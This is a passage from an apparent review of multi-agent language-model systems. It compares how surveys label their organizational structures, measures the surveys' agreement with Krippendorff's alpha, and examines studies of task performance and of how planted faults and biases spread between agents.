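| AgentVerse (recruits expert agents) | | Decentralized (text: also hierarchical) | | | Decentralized | |
| AutoGen (toolkit for agent conversations) | | | | Decentralized | Mixed | |
| FORD (debate on commonsense questions) | Centralized and decentralized | Decentralized | | | | |
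| ChatEval (panel that grades text) | Centralized and decentralized | Hierarchical | | | | |
| Exchange-of-Thought (four message layouts) | | Decentralized | | Hybrid | | |
| SPP (a manager creates personas) | | Hierarchical | | | Centralized | |
| SoA (writes large programs) | | Decentralized | Hierarchical | | | |
| AgentCoord (design tool) | | Centralized | Team | | | |
| MADR (fact-checking debate) | | | Hybrid | Decentralized | | |
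| EconAgent (economic simulation) | Decentralized | | Society | | | |
| ReCon (players of the game Avalon) | Decentralized | | Team | | | |
| MDAgents (adapts to a medical case) | | | | Hybrid | | Hierarchical (*InconLens*) |
| AgentCF (users and products as agents) | Decentralized | Decentralized | | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues' group-behavior experiments | Decentralized | Decentralized | | | | |
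| LLM-Blender, AutoAct and Meta-Prompting (three systems) | | Centralized | | Centralized | | |

Only six of the 26 systems get the same word from every source that labels them. Six sources give MetaGPT six different labels, and the paper *ST-EVO* adds a seventh, "chain".

### A rule for translating the labels

Some of these differences are only differences of vocabulary, so a fair comparison has to translate the labels first. A simple rule sorts them into four groups:

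- **Central:** "centralized".
- **Ranked:** "layered" and "hierarchical".
- **Peer:** "decentralized" and "flat".
- **Mixed:** "hybrid", "mixed", or two labels from different groups above.

The rule leaves out "team", "society" and "shared message pool" because these labels don't specify who sends messages to whom. Guo and colleagues give MetaGPT two labels, which therefore become "ranked". If a survey contradicts itself, the label in its summary table takes priority. A label from the text or a figure counts only when the table has none.

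The two research papers together label only five of the systems, so the main calculation uses just the five surveys. That leaves 22 systems with at least two translated labels each, and 55 labels in total: 25 peer, 12 ranked, 10 mixed and 8 central.

### Calculating the agreement

The simplest measure is how often two surveys that label the same system give it the same label. A system with n labels has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of labels. ChatDev has four labels, all "ranked", so all six of its pairs match. MetaGPT also has four (ranked, peer, central and ranked), but only one of its six pairs matches. Across all 22 systems, 25 of 49 pairs match, or 51%.

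Some of those matches would happen by chance, since almost half of the labels are "peer". Krippendorff's alpha is a coefficient that corrects for this and can handle systems with different numbers of labels:

α = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

To find A, take the share of matching pairs for each system and average the shares, giving each system a weight equal to its number of labels. MetaGPT contributes 4 × 1/6 = 0.67 and ChatDev contributes 4 × 1 = 4. The 22 contributions add up to 26.67, so

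A = 26.67 / 55 = 0.485

This is slightly lower than the raw 51% because counting pairs gives extra weight to systems with the most labels. Du and colleagues' debate system alone accounts for ten of the 49 pairs.

E is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 55 are the same:

E = (25 × 24 + 12 × 11 + 10 × 9 + 8 × 7) / (55 × 54) = 878 / 2,970 = 0.296

Therefore

α = (0.485 − 0.296) / (1 − 0.296) = 0.27

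The surveys agree more often than chance would predict, but they get only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Other reasonable rules give somewhat different numbers:

| Rule | Matching pairs | α |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25 of 49 (51%) | 0.27 |
| "Central" and "ranked" become one group | 28 of 49 (57%) | 0.29 |
| The two research papers also count | 28 of 59 (47%) | 0.24 |
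| ChatDev takes its label from Tran and colleagues' text | 22 of 49 (45%) | 0.21 |
| "Team" and "society" count as groups of their own | 25 of 63 (40%) | 0.19 |

The calculation is only an illustration on a small sample. Changing one survey's label for one system lowers α from 0.27 to 0.21, so the second decimal place means little. The systems are also not a random selection, since each had to be well known enough for two surveys to label it. The survey by Tran and colleagues has a large influence on the result because it is part of 31 of the 49 pairs. Its label matches the other survey's in 14 of those pairs (45%), while the labels match in 11 of the remaining 18 (61%).

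The surveys are not independent either. Tran and colleagues repeat Guo and colleagues' definitions of layered and decentralized communication almost word for word. They also repeat a sentence about DyLAN, so the two surveys' agreement on that system is weak evidence that the label is right. Even so, the surveys' translated labels match for only four of the nine systems that both label, so the two groups evidently applied the shared definitions differently.

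### Why the labels differ

The 24 mismatched pairs that remain after translation have several causes. Assigning each pair to one cause takes some judgment, but the rough proportions are useful:

| Main cause | Mismatched pairs | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts of one system | 13 | CAMEL, MedAgents, DyLAN, FORD, ChatEval, Exchange-of-Thought, AutoAgents, AutoGen, MADR |
| Different questions | 5 | MetaGPT |
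| Careless filing | 4 | Debate of Du and colleagues |
| Different words | 1 | SPP |
| Unclear | 1 | SoA |

Differences in wording cause most of the variety in the original table but little of what remains after translation. For ChatDev, "layered" and "hierarchical" mean the same thing, as do "decentralized" and "flat" for the debate. The one case the rule misses is SPP, in which a managing agent creates several personas that then work on the problem together. Tran and colleagues call this hierarchical and Zhao and colleagues call it centralized, but one manager with a single level of workers fits both descriptions.

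The labels for MetaGPT differ mainly because the surveys describe different aspects of the system. "Shared message pool" describes where the documents are stored, and "team" describes how the work is divided. Zhao and colleagues call the system hierarchical because they see higher-level agents planning and delegating to lower-level ones. All three descriptions could be true of the same software.

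Luo and colleagues call MetaGPT centralized because specialized managers control its roles and phases. But their definition of centralized control also requires that the other agents communicate only with the controller. MetaGPT's agents read each other's documents from a shared pool, so the system meets only part of the definition. A reader who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that a faulty document can't pass between two workers without going through a manager.

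The same cause explains some pairs that the calculation leaves out. For example, Guo and colleagues label the Avalon studies decentralized because the players talk directly to each other, while Yan and colleagues classify one of them, ReCon, as "team", which doesn't conflict with the first label.

Surveys most often label the same system differently because they look at different parts of it. For example, Luo and colleagues call CAMEL a hybrid because they describe agents that work as equals within a group while a central authority coordinates the groups. Xie and colleagues look at a single pair, in which an AI user instructs an AI assistant, and call it layered. Zhao and colleagues call it decentralized. If all three recorded each channel, its direction and who gives the instructions, they could describe CAMEL without choosing a single word for it.

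Guo and colleagues often deal with this problem by listing two labels, as they do for FORD, whose agents include a proponent, an opponent and a judge. But two labels in the same table can also mean that a study compares several designs, rather than that one design has both features. This is why a study of robot teams is listed as both "centralized" and "decentralized". A reader has to open the study to find out which meaning applies.

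The translation rule counts "centralized and decentralized" as different from "decentralized". If we instead count two surveys as agreeing whenever they have at least one label in common, the share of matching pairs rises from 51% to 65%. This looser rule may be fairer for a literature search, but it is too generous for a safety review, because the label that the surveys don't share may be the one that shows the system has a central agent.

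Toolkits and design tools are a special case because they have no fixed structure. Developers can use AutoGen to define many patterns of conversation. Luo and colleagues call it decentralized, citing its group chats, while Zhao and colleagues record more than one pattern. Tran and colleagues label AgentCoord centralized, although it is a visual tool for designing coordination strategies. For such software, the label should apply to the system someone builds with it.

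### Mistakes in filing

Some disagreements are within a single survey. Tran and colleagues say there are four main classes of communication structure but list only three. The missing class may be the shared message pool, which is the fourth structure in Guo and colleagues' list. Or Tran and colleagues may have counted "decentralized" and "distributed" separately before combining them. Their abstract instead lists peer-to-peer, centralized and distributed structures.

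Their summary table lists Du and colleagues' debate in both the decentralized and the hierarchical rows without explaining why. The debaters have equal status and all read each other's answers, so the hierarchical entry is probably a mistake. That entry accounts for four of the 24 mismatched pairs. The table lists AgentVerse only as decentralized, but the text uses it as an example of a hierarchical structure, in which agents with different backgrounds choose a site for a hydrogen storage station. The example mentions no levels or ranks.

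Two other entries look wrong even without a second survey for comparison. OKR-Agent is in the decentralized row, although its paper's title includes "Hierarchical Self-Collaboration". The same row includes a 2024 system by Jeyakumar, Ahmad and Gabriel. Elsewhere, Tran and colleagues say that an orchestrator in that system divides the request into a graph of tasks and another agent combines the results. This is close to the usual picture of a centralized system.

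Luo and colleagues are similarly inconsistent about which methods are hybrid. Their overview figure lists three hybrid methods, KnowAgent, WKM and Textgrad. Their table lists six entirely different ones, including CAMEL and DyLAN. The figure, however, lists CAMEL as decentralized. Readers would therefore report different findings from the same survey depending on whether they cite the figure or the table.

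Xie and colleagues may also be wrong to label ChatDev "centralized". They describe one agent that assigns tasks to others and combines their outputs, which does not match ChatDev's fixed sequence of phases. The log-reading tool MAScope gave some ChatDev runs the same label, but a label that fits only some runs describes the design poorly.

Mistakes like these are understandable in surveys that cover more than a hundred papers. They don't make the surveys useless, but they make it unsafe to copy a label from a table without reading the passage that explains it. If the survey has no such passage, the reviewer should check the system's own paper.

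### Taxonomies that test their coders

Some researchers measure how consistently people can apply their categories. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for faults in communication between agents, such as lost, late or incomplete messages. They collected 57 descriptions of faults and effects from 31 standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies, and merged them into 43 candidate concepts.

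After a trial with ten, two researchers independently coded all 43 concepts. They recorded where each fault starts, what the receiving agent sees and what happens to the system afterward. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two coders for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.86 for the three questions. A third researcher settled the remaining disagreements, and the process produced 29 final categories. Researchers also measured agreement between coders for MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems.

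Comparing these kappas directly with the α of 0.27 would be unfair to the surveys. Zhou and colleagues' coders belonged to one team, used the same categories and practiced on the same examples. The surveys were written separately, each with its own categories. A better test would be to give two people the definitions from one survey, have them label the same 30 systems independently, and compare the results. None of the five surveys reports such a test, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from vague definitions and how much from differences between the schemes.

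High agreement between coders doesn't show that a category is useful for the purpose at hand, because two people can learn to apply a useless category consistently. For example, they might agree that every star-shaped system is "centralized" without learning whether the agent in the middle can stop the others.

Reviewers may find the way Zhou and colleagues divided the questions as useful as their test. They record where a fault starts separately from what the receiver sees, because one network problem can appear to agents in several ways, and different problems can look the same. Surveys could likewise record separately where messages are stored, who receives them and who gives instructions. MetaGPT would then have an answer to each question, and most of its labels would no longer conflict.

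### Do surveys need to agree?

Surveys can reasonably give the same system different labels, because each survey's categories should suit its readers. Two libraries can likewise shelve the same book differently, one under history and the other under economics, without either being wrong. A researcher looking for systems with specialized groups of agents can find MetaGPT under "team", and requiring every survey to label it "hierarchical" would make that search harder.

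The surveys also don't all claim that a system has only one correct label. Yan and colleagues say that some designs don't fit a single architecture. Zhao and colleagues write that a hybrid should be classified by the mechanisms it combines at each level, rather than placed in a single cell of their table. Reducing these descriptions to four groups discards information that both teams deliberately kept, so the calculation probably makes the surveys look worse than they are.

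This defense works when surveys use different vocabulary or address different questions. It does not work when a survey's text and table contradict each other, because even a reader who accepts the survey's purpose and definitions cannot tell which label its authors intended.

It also stops working when someone uses a label outside the survey to draw a conclusion about a particular system. Xie and colleagues built their own centralized, decentralized and layered systems for their experiments, so their label for ChatDev does not affect their measurements. But a ChatDev user who wants to know which of those results applies would choose the centralized system's results based on Xie and colleagues' own example, and the layered system's results based on Guo and colleagues' label. The user can decide only by comparing ChatDev's message links, schedule and authority structure with those of the systems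 in the experiment.

A reviewer who reports a label should name its source and the definition behind it. For example, someone else can check "hierarchical, because higher-level agents assign work to lower-level ones" against the code. If two surveys give the same label, it is also worth checking whether the later one took its description from the earlier one.

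## Predicting task performance from the organizational label

A label is of little use to a developer unless systems with that label perform alike, even if every survey agrees on the label. Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They built every system themselves, so each label has a known meaning. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The revised paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a design, a model and a benchmark. Their January 2026 summary gives an older count of 180, from before they added the last two benchmarks.

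### One agent and four teams

The designs differ in who exchanges messages and who produces the final answer. A turn is one step of reasoning and response.

| Design | Messages | Final answer | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | The agent's own | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three workers report to an aggregator, which sends nothing back | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote | 11.4 |
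| Decentralized | Three agents all exchange messages in rounds of debate | The agents reach a consensus | 26.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator exchanges messages with three workers for up to five rounds | The orchestrator combines the workers' results | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | As in the centralized design, plus some messages between workers | The orchestrator combines the workers' results | 44.3 |

The designs had the same tools, prompts and reasoning budgets, and the single agent got extra rounds to make up for the teams' parallel work. But the designs differed in cost. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text, and the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the centralized teams. Since their success rates were almost equal, the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

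### Where extra agents helped and hurt

On average, the multi-agent systems scored 0.3% lower than a single agent. The changes are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as +10%. This average combines very large gains and losses:

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
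| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

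In the logs of one finance task, a single agent searched for merger news, looked briefly at company filings and then spent five more turns following leads one at a time. In the centralized team, one worker studied news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The independent design also gained 57% on the finance benchmark, about 70% of the centralized gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from covering several sources at once, which doesn't require an orchestrator.

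PlanCraft tasks are often short, and their steps have to be done in order. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team split this among three workers, but only one did necessary work. Another researched the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous, and the third checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

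That log explains the centralized design's 50.3% loss better than the independent design's 70.0% loss, because independent workers exchange no messages. Kim and colleagues attribute the independent design's weak results to isolated agents repeating mistakes that nobody corrects. Joining three answers without choosing between them probably also hurts performance when a task requires one correct sequence of moves.

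"Centralized" therefore describes both the system with the best result in the experiment and one that scored half as much as a single agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is whether the task divides into parts that agents can work on separately. They also give each benchmark a complexity score, which is almost the same for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419). A developer cannot use this score to predict results on a new task because it partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark.

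### How much the label adds to a prediction

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate. They tested it by cross-validation, which means fitting it to four-fifths of the configurations, predicting the rest, and repeating this until they had predicted every configuration. They measured the fit as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

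An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Information in the equation | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|
| Model capability, number of tools, number of agents | 0.360 |
| The above, plus coordination measures | 0.363 |
| The above, plus the single agent's score on the task | 0.358 |
| The above, plus interactions between these factors | 0.373 |

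The coordination measures include the number of extra turns, message density and the overlap between agents' work. Adding them raises R² by only 0.003. For the full equation, the standard deviation of R² across the five rounds of testing was 0.17, so all the differences in the table are too small to mean much.

Yet the full equation picked the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for capability alone and 20% expected from random choice. The equation can choose well despite its poor R² because choosing a design only requires ranking the designs correctly. Suppose three designs score 60%, 65% and 70% on a task, and the equation predicts 40%, 45% and 50%. Every prediction is 20 points too low, but the equation still picks the best design.

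The 87% also applies only to familiar tasks, since the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. Each benchmark has a different number of tools (2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 16), so that number can partly act as a label for the benchmark in the equation. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted its scores poorly.

The equation also poorly predicted which design would work best for new models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best, with a score of 56%. Hybrid teams scored 39% to 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team was best for each model.

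### Coordination measures that only repeat the label

For each coordination measure, Kim and colleagues gave each design a single value and used it for every model and benchmark. For example, every centralized configuration has an overhead of 285% extra turns, whether the team is researching a merger or crafting a wall. The equation therefore has no information about how a particular team coordinated beyond its label.

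This makes it impossible to separate the effects of the measures. Four yes-or-no variables and a constant term are enough to tell five designs apart, but this equation has five coordination measures, so at least one of them can be calculated from the others. The values also seem to come from only the first four benchmarks. The table of coordination measures lists a single agent's success rate as 46.6%, which is its average on those four, while its average on all six is about 45.5%.

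Claims about individual measures therefore need caution. Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. But decentralized teams outperformed a single agent on Workbench, the benchmark with the most tools. The coefficient supporting the conclusion is also no longer significant (p = 0.205) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

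The best-known practical rule from the paper is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. It comes from two terms in the equation. With the other terms held constant, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, or a score of about 45%. On the two newest benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether any team would beat the single agent.

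This support is weaker than it appears. Each score came from only 20 tasks, and the rule compares one single-agent score with the best of four team scores. Even if all the designs were equally good, the best of four would usually beat a single agent that scored low by chance. The term that represents the rule also loses significance under the same correction (p = 0.105). The single agent's score itself remains significant, but this mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The rule is still a reasonable first guess, but Workbench is an exception, since decentralized teams beat a single agent that scored 62.9%.

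### Two meanings of error amplification

Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two very different measures. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply ratios of failure rates of 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent teams and 53.7/53.4 = 1.01 for centralized ones.

The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. The 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks, and a team that failed every task would have only 1/0.534 = 1.87 times that failure rate.

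The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret for independent teams, because their workers never coordinate. The paper's count of error types lists no coordination failures for them, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones. But a separate count of factual errors supports the general ranking. Designs in which agents check each other averaged 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams had 4.6% more.

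Trace-level amplification does not significantly predict performance in the regression, either alone (p = 0.658) or combined with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's score has a p-value of 0.022, but is not significant after correcting for testing 19 terms at once. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 therefore does not prove that an orchestrator stops errors. Experiments that plant an error and follow it would test that better.

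### Historical institutions as designs

Fei and colleagues provide another set of labels with their seven historical institutions. They ran these designs and a single agent with three models on 23 short tool-use tasks and 104 longer tasks with several steps. The best and worst designs were:

| Model | Short tasks: best | Short tasks: worst | Long tasks: best | Long tasks: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
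| MiniMax M2.5 | Tang China, 88.2% | Single agent, 31.1% | Qin-Han China, 49.8% | US federal, 37.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Mongol Empire, 67.3% | Soviet, 8.7% | Soviet, 55.5% | Single agent, 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Edo Japan, 87.7% | Tang China, 27.2% | Qin-Han China, 25.4% | US federal, 15.7% |

On the short tasks, the Tang design was the best for one model and the worst for another. With Kimi, the Soviet design was the worst on the short tasks and the best on the long ones. The gap between the best and worst designs shrank from 57–61 points on the short tasks to 8–12 points on the long ones.

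The broader labels don't predict performance any better. The Mongol and Soviet designs are both pipelines without review, but with Kimi their scores on the short tasks differed by 58.6 points, and no two designs in that test differed by more.

Some of these gaps have little to do with organization. Each institution has its own prompts, and Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, design and benchmark only once. They also did not match token budgets. With MiniMax, the single agent used about 9,000 tokens per short task and the Tang design used 92,000, so the Tang design's lead may partly come from extra computation.

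### Giving the single agent the same chances

A fairer comparison allows the single agent to use more computation too, for example by taking a majority vote among several of its answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed nine published studies to see how much this matters. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%, so debate appears to help only when it is compared with the single answer.

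Across 474 comparisons with a vote or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of cases. Their average was lower for all five types of communication graph. These results partly depend on how researchers count agents, since Du and colleagues would call the vote itself a multi-agent system.

The audit does not show how often teams help in general, because six of its nine studies were designed to challenge multi-agent systems. It also includes only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on the two newest benchmarks, so it leaves out the large gains they reported in finance.

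Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. (This Tran is not the lead author of the survey.) If C is everything a single agent can read, M is the messages that agents write from it and Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is the amount of information one variable gives about another. Messages written from C cannot contain more information about the answer than C itself. In tests on questions that require several facts, the single agent was the best design or statistically tied with the best at every reasoning budget except the smallest, 100 tokens.

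The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. It also doesn't cover teams that collect new information with their tools, as the finance workers did.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model an agent that makes more mistakes as its record grows. Handing the work to a fresh agent avoids some of those mistakes but may lose information. In their illustrative example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. If a new agent takes over after five transactions, the handover adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of failure but lowers the risk at each later step by about 0.85 points. These reductions total 1.7 points after two steps and 2.55 after three, so the handover lowers the overall risk only if at least three steps remain.

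They also tested the model on a real ledger task. They used separate measurements of both costs to predict that teams of five-step agents would start to win at about ten transactions. The teams won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine points of the predictions. The test covered only one task and one language model, and it included no runs near the predicted crossover. Still, the model offers a plausible explanation for the PlanCraft result, since a team has little chance to recover the cost of passing work along when a task lasts three turns.

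### Same label, better division of work

How well a team divides the work can matter more than its label. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that automatically design centralized teams. A vote among five answers from one model usually did better than these teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, on which teams using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved.

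The researchers then designed a team by hand for a task that involved finding investors' trades in long price tables and calculating when each investor would reach a profit target. Ordinary program code sent each investor's data to separate agents for extraction and calculation, then compared the dates. This design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%. The team was centrally coordinated, like the automatically designed ones, but the researchers had divided the work to suit the task.

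A team can also use fewer input tokens than one agent. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used about four times as many as the team because its prompt contained the instructions for every role. The team scored slightly lower with reasoning models and slightly higher with other models.

### Newer and mixed models

Cai and colleagues compared a centralized team with a single agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. Across five benchmarks, the team averaged 68.2% and the single agent 66.7%, but the team cost 5.9 times as much. A single agent with an improved prompt did about as well as the team, scoring 68.3%, and cost about the same as the original single agent.

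Most of the team's advantage came from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, where the team scored 61.6% and the single agent 52.6%. Telling the single agent to reason step by step raised its score to 61.0%.

The label also doesn't specify which model does which job. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. The centralized teams averaged 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model, while the decentralized teams averaged 2.0 points above. For all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, though only by 2 to 5 points.

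The paper is inconsistent about how the all-Claude Sonnet 4.5 team scored. A chart shows 32%, but a table implies 43%. A team with a Sonnet 3.7 orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 workers scored 42%, so the mixed team did either ten points better or one point worse.

Mixing models in a centralized team is not always a mistake, as the cheaper mixed team that Cai and colleagues built shows.

### Using a label to choose a design

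A developer should first try a single agent with a carefully written prompt and, for questions with short answers, a vote among several attempts. If that isn't good enough, whether to try a team depends on the task. A team is most promising when agents can work on separate parts at the same time, or when the work produces a longer record than one agent can use well. For a short job whose steps depend on each other, extra agents are likely to make performance worse.

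At this point, labels are useful for making a shortlist. Centralized and decentralized designs are sensible candidates for research across several sources. The independent design is worth including as a comparison because it takes little compute and shows how much of any gain comes from parallel work alone.

The developer then has to test the candidates on the actual task with the model they plan to use. If p is the success rate and n is the number of test tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

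1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points with 20 tasks, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. Twenty tasks are therefore enough to detect a large drop like the one on PlanCraft, but not to choose between two designs that are five points apart. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model, because the best design for the old model may be the worst for the new one.

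## Predicting how errors spread from the organizational label

A safety reviewer needs to know what one agent's mistake does to the final result. Suppose a system has five agents, and each errs with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of a wrong result depends on how the system uses their work:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent does one part, and all five parts must be right | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |
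| The same, with a checker that catches and corrects 75% of errors | 1 − 0.975⁵ | 12% |
| All five answer the same question and take a majority vote | 10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵ | 0.9% |

The checker lowers each agent's chance of leaving an error from 0.1 to 0.025. The last row is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five agents are wrong, assuming the worst case, in which all the wrong agents give the same answer.

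The label "independent" fits both the first and last arrangements, since the agents exchange no messages in either. But the first is almost 50 times as likely to fail.

The figures also assume that the agents' errors are unrelated, although different models often make the same mistakes. If all five agents always erred together, voting and the divided task would both fail 10% of the time. Voting would then be no better than asking one agent, while the divided task would fail less often than the table suggests.

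### Two studies with opposite rankings

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from logs. Two other studies planted faults instead, and they ranked the same labels in opposite orders.

The first study is by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They took six existing systems, two for each of the labels "linear", "flat" and "hierarchical", and made one agent in each faulty. They either rewrote the agent's profile so that it made subtle mistakes or altered a fifth of the lines in its messages. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging texts, all scored from 0 to 100. Average scores fell by 5.5 points for the hierarchical systems, 10.5 for the flat ones and 23.7 for the linear ones. The three types ranked in the same order with both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways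 of planting errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems.

Zhou and colleagues, whose taxonomy of message faults appeared earlier, introduced faults into the messages between agents rather than the agents themselves. (This is not the Zhou who worked with Huang.) Some messages never arrived, and others arrived late, incomplete, out of date or with altered content. Across more than 29,000 runs with three models from 2026, the flat system succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the sequential system and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

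The two studies used the labels for very different systems:

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | CAMEL, in which one agent instructs another; SPP, in which one model plays several personas | A chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker, plus a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker |
| Hierarchical | A judge above two debaters; AgentVerse, in which a critic gives the final result | A supervisor that instructs one worker and decides from its evidence |
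| Linear or sequential | MetaGPT; a team of analyst, coder and tester | The same chain without the direct link |
| Fault | One agent does its work badly | One message goes wrong |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the top agent, which receives several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask. In the other study, the supervisor receives evidence from only one worker, and only once, while the decision-maker in the flat system receives the evidence twice. The most resilient design in both studies therefore had a second path to the agent that decides, although Huang and colleagues called that design hierarchical and the other team called it flat.

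Neither team's "flat" systems fit the term well. Huang and colleagues define a flat system as one in which every agent has a two-way link with every other, so a chain with one extra link would not qualify. They also define a hierarchy as a tree without cycles, which excludes their own example of debaters who answer each other.

The second paths also protect against different faults. The debaters work out their answers separately, so the judge has two sources. In the flat system of Zhou and colleagues, one worker's evidence travels by two routes, so a mistake by that worker would reach the decision-maker by both. That system would probably do much worse with a faulty worker.

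Its results with damaged messages support the same conclusion. The direct link starts after the worker has produced the evidence. When the worker's last message failed to arrive, the link raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points over either of the other systems. When the fault came earlier, it raised the rate by less than one point.

The 53.0% figure therefore depends heavily on where the researchers put the faults. In the main experiment, five of the six fault conditions affected the last handover of evidence, which is where the extra link helps. If all the faults had come earlier, the three systems would have been almost tied. For some tasks, a run also counted as a failure if the required evidence didn't reach the decision-maker, even when the answer was correct, so the hierarchical system may have answered correctly in more than the 3.2% of runs counted as successes.

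### What extra paths carry

Chataigner and colleagues tested a wider range of shapes, using five copies of one model in each. The agents made yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with biased ones, always "true" for men and "false" for women, with a sexist reason attached. They counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

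The chain and the cycle were the most affected. With Qwen3-8B, the model most likely to adopt the bias, replacing the first agent's answers in the chain changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions. In the full mesh and the partial mesh, few decisions changed unless the researchers replaced four of the five agents' answers. Even then, only 12% of decisions changed on average in the full mesh.

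An agent in the chain has no other answer to weigh against a biased one, whereas an agent in the full mesh can compare it with three other answers and its own earlier one. Individual agents also changed their decisions less often in the meshes, so the vote at the end explains only part of the difference. The vote did keep some of the remaining changes from affecting the final decision. In one test of the partial mesh with four biased agents, 10% of the agents' decisions changed but only 5% of the final decisions did.

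Combining several answers can also reduce ordinary random errors. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave a small model a 12-step task in which each step updates a number and two other values. The chain used one agent per step. The star used four agents and a judge, and the mesh used four agents that criticized each other's proposals and then voted. If each agent's error has a typical size σ and the errors are independent, the average of k answers has a typical error of

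σ / √k

With four agents, the error should therefore be half as large as in the chain. The total error over the 12 steps was 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star, so the chain's error was 1.7 to 1.8 times as large as the other two.

When the researchers changed an input value, the final value moved by 444 in the star, compared with 238 in the chain and 247 in the mesh. The star therefore ranked worst on this measure, although it had ranked best on the other. This was a small case study with one model and one task, and results varied widely between runs, so the exact figures matter less than the change in ranking.

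Extra paths can also spread false information. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, ran 900 tasks with four smaller models and five communication graphs. In some tasks they gave one agent an important marked item, such as the name of a required data source, and measured how far through the graph it traveled. In others they gave one agent a false statement and counted how many later responses relied on it. The table compares the full mesh with a converging graph, in which separate branches feed into one agent:

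| Model | Marked item, full mesh | Marked item, converging | False statement, full mesh | False statement, converging |
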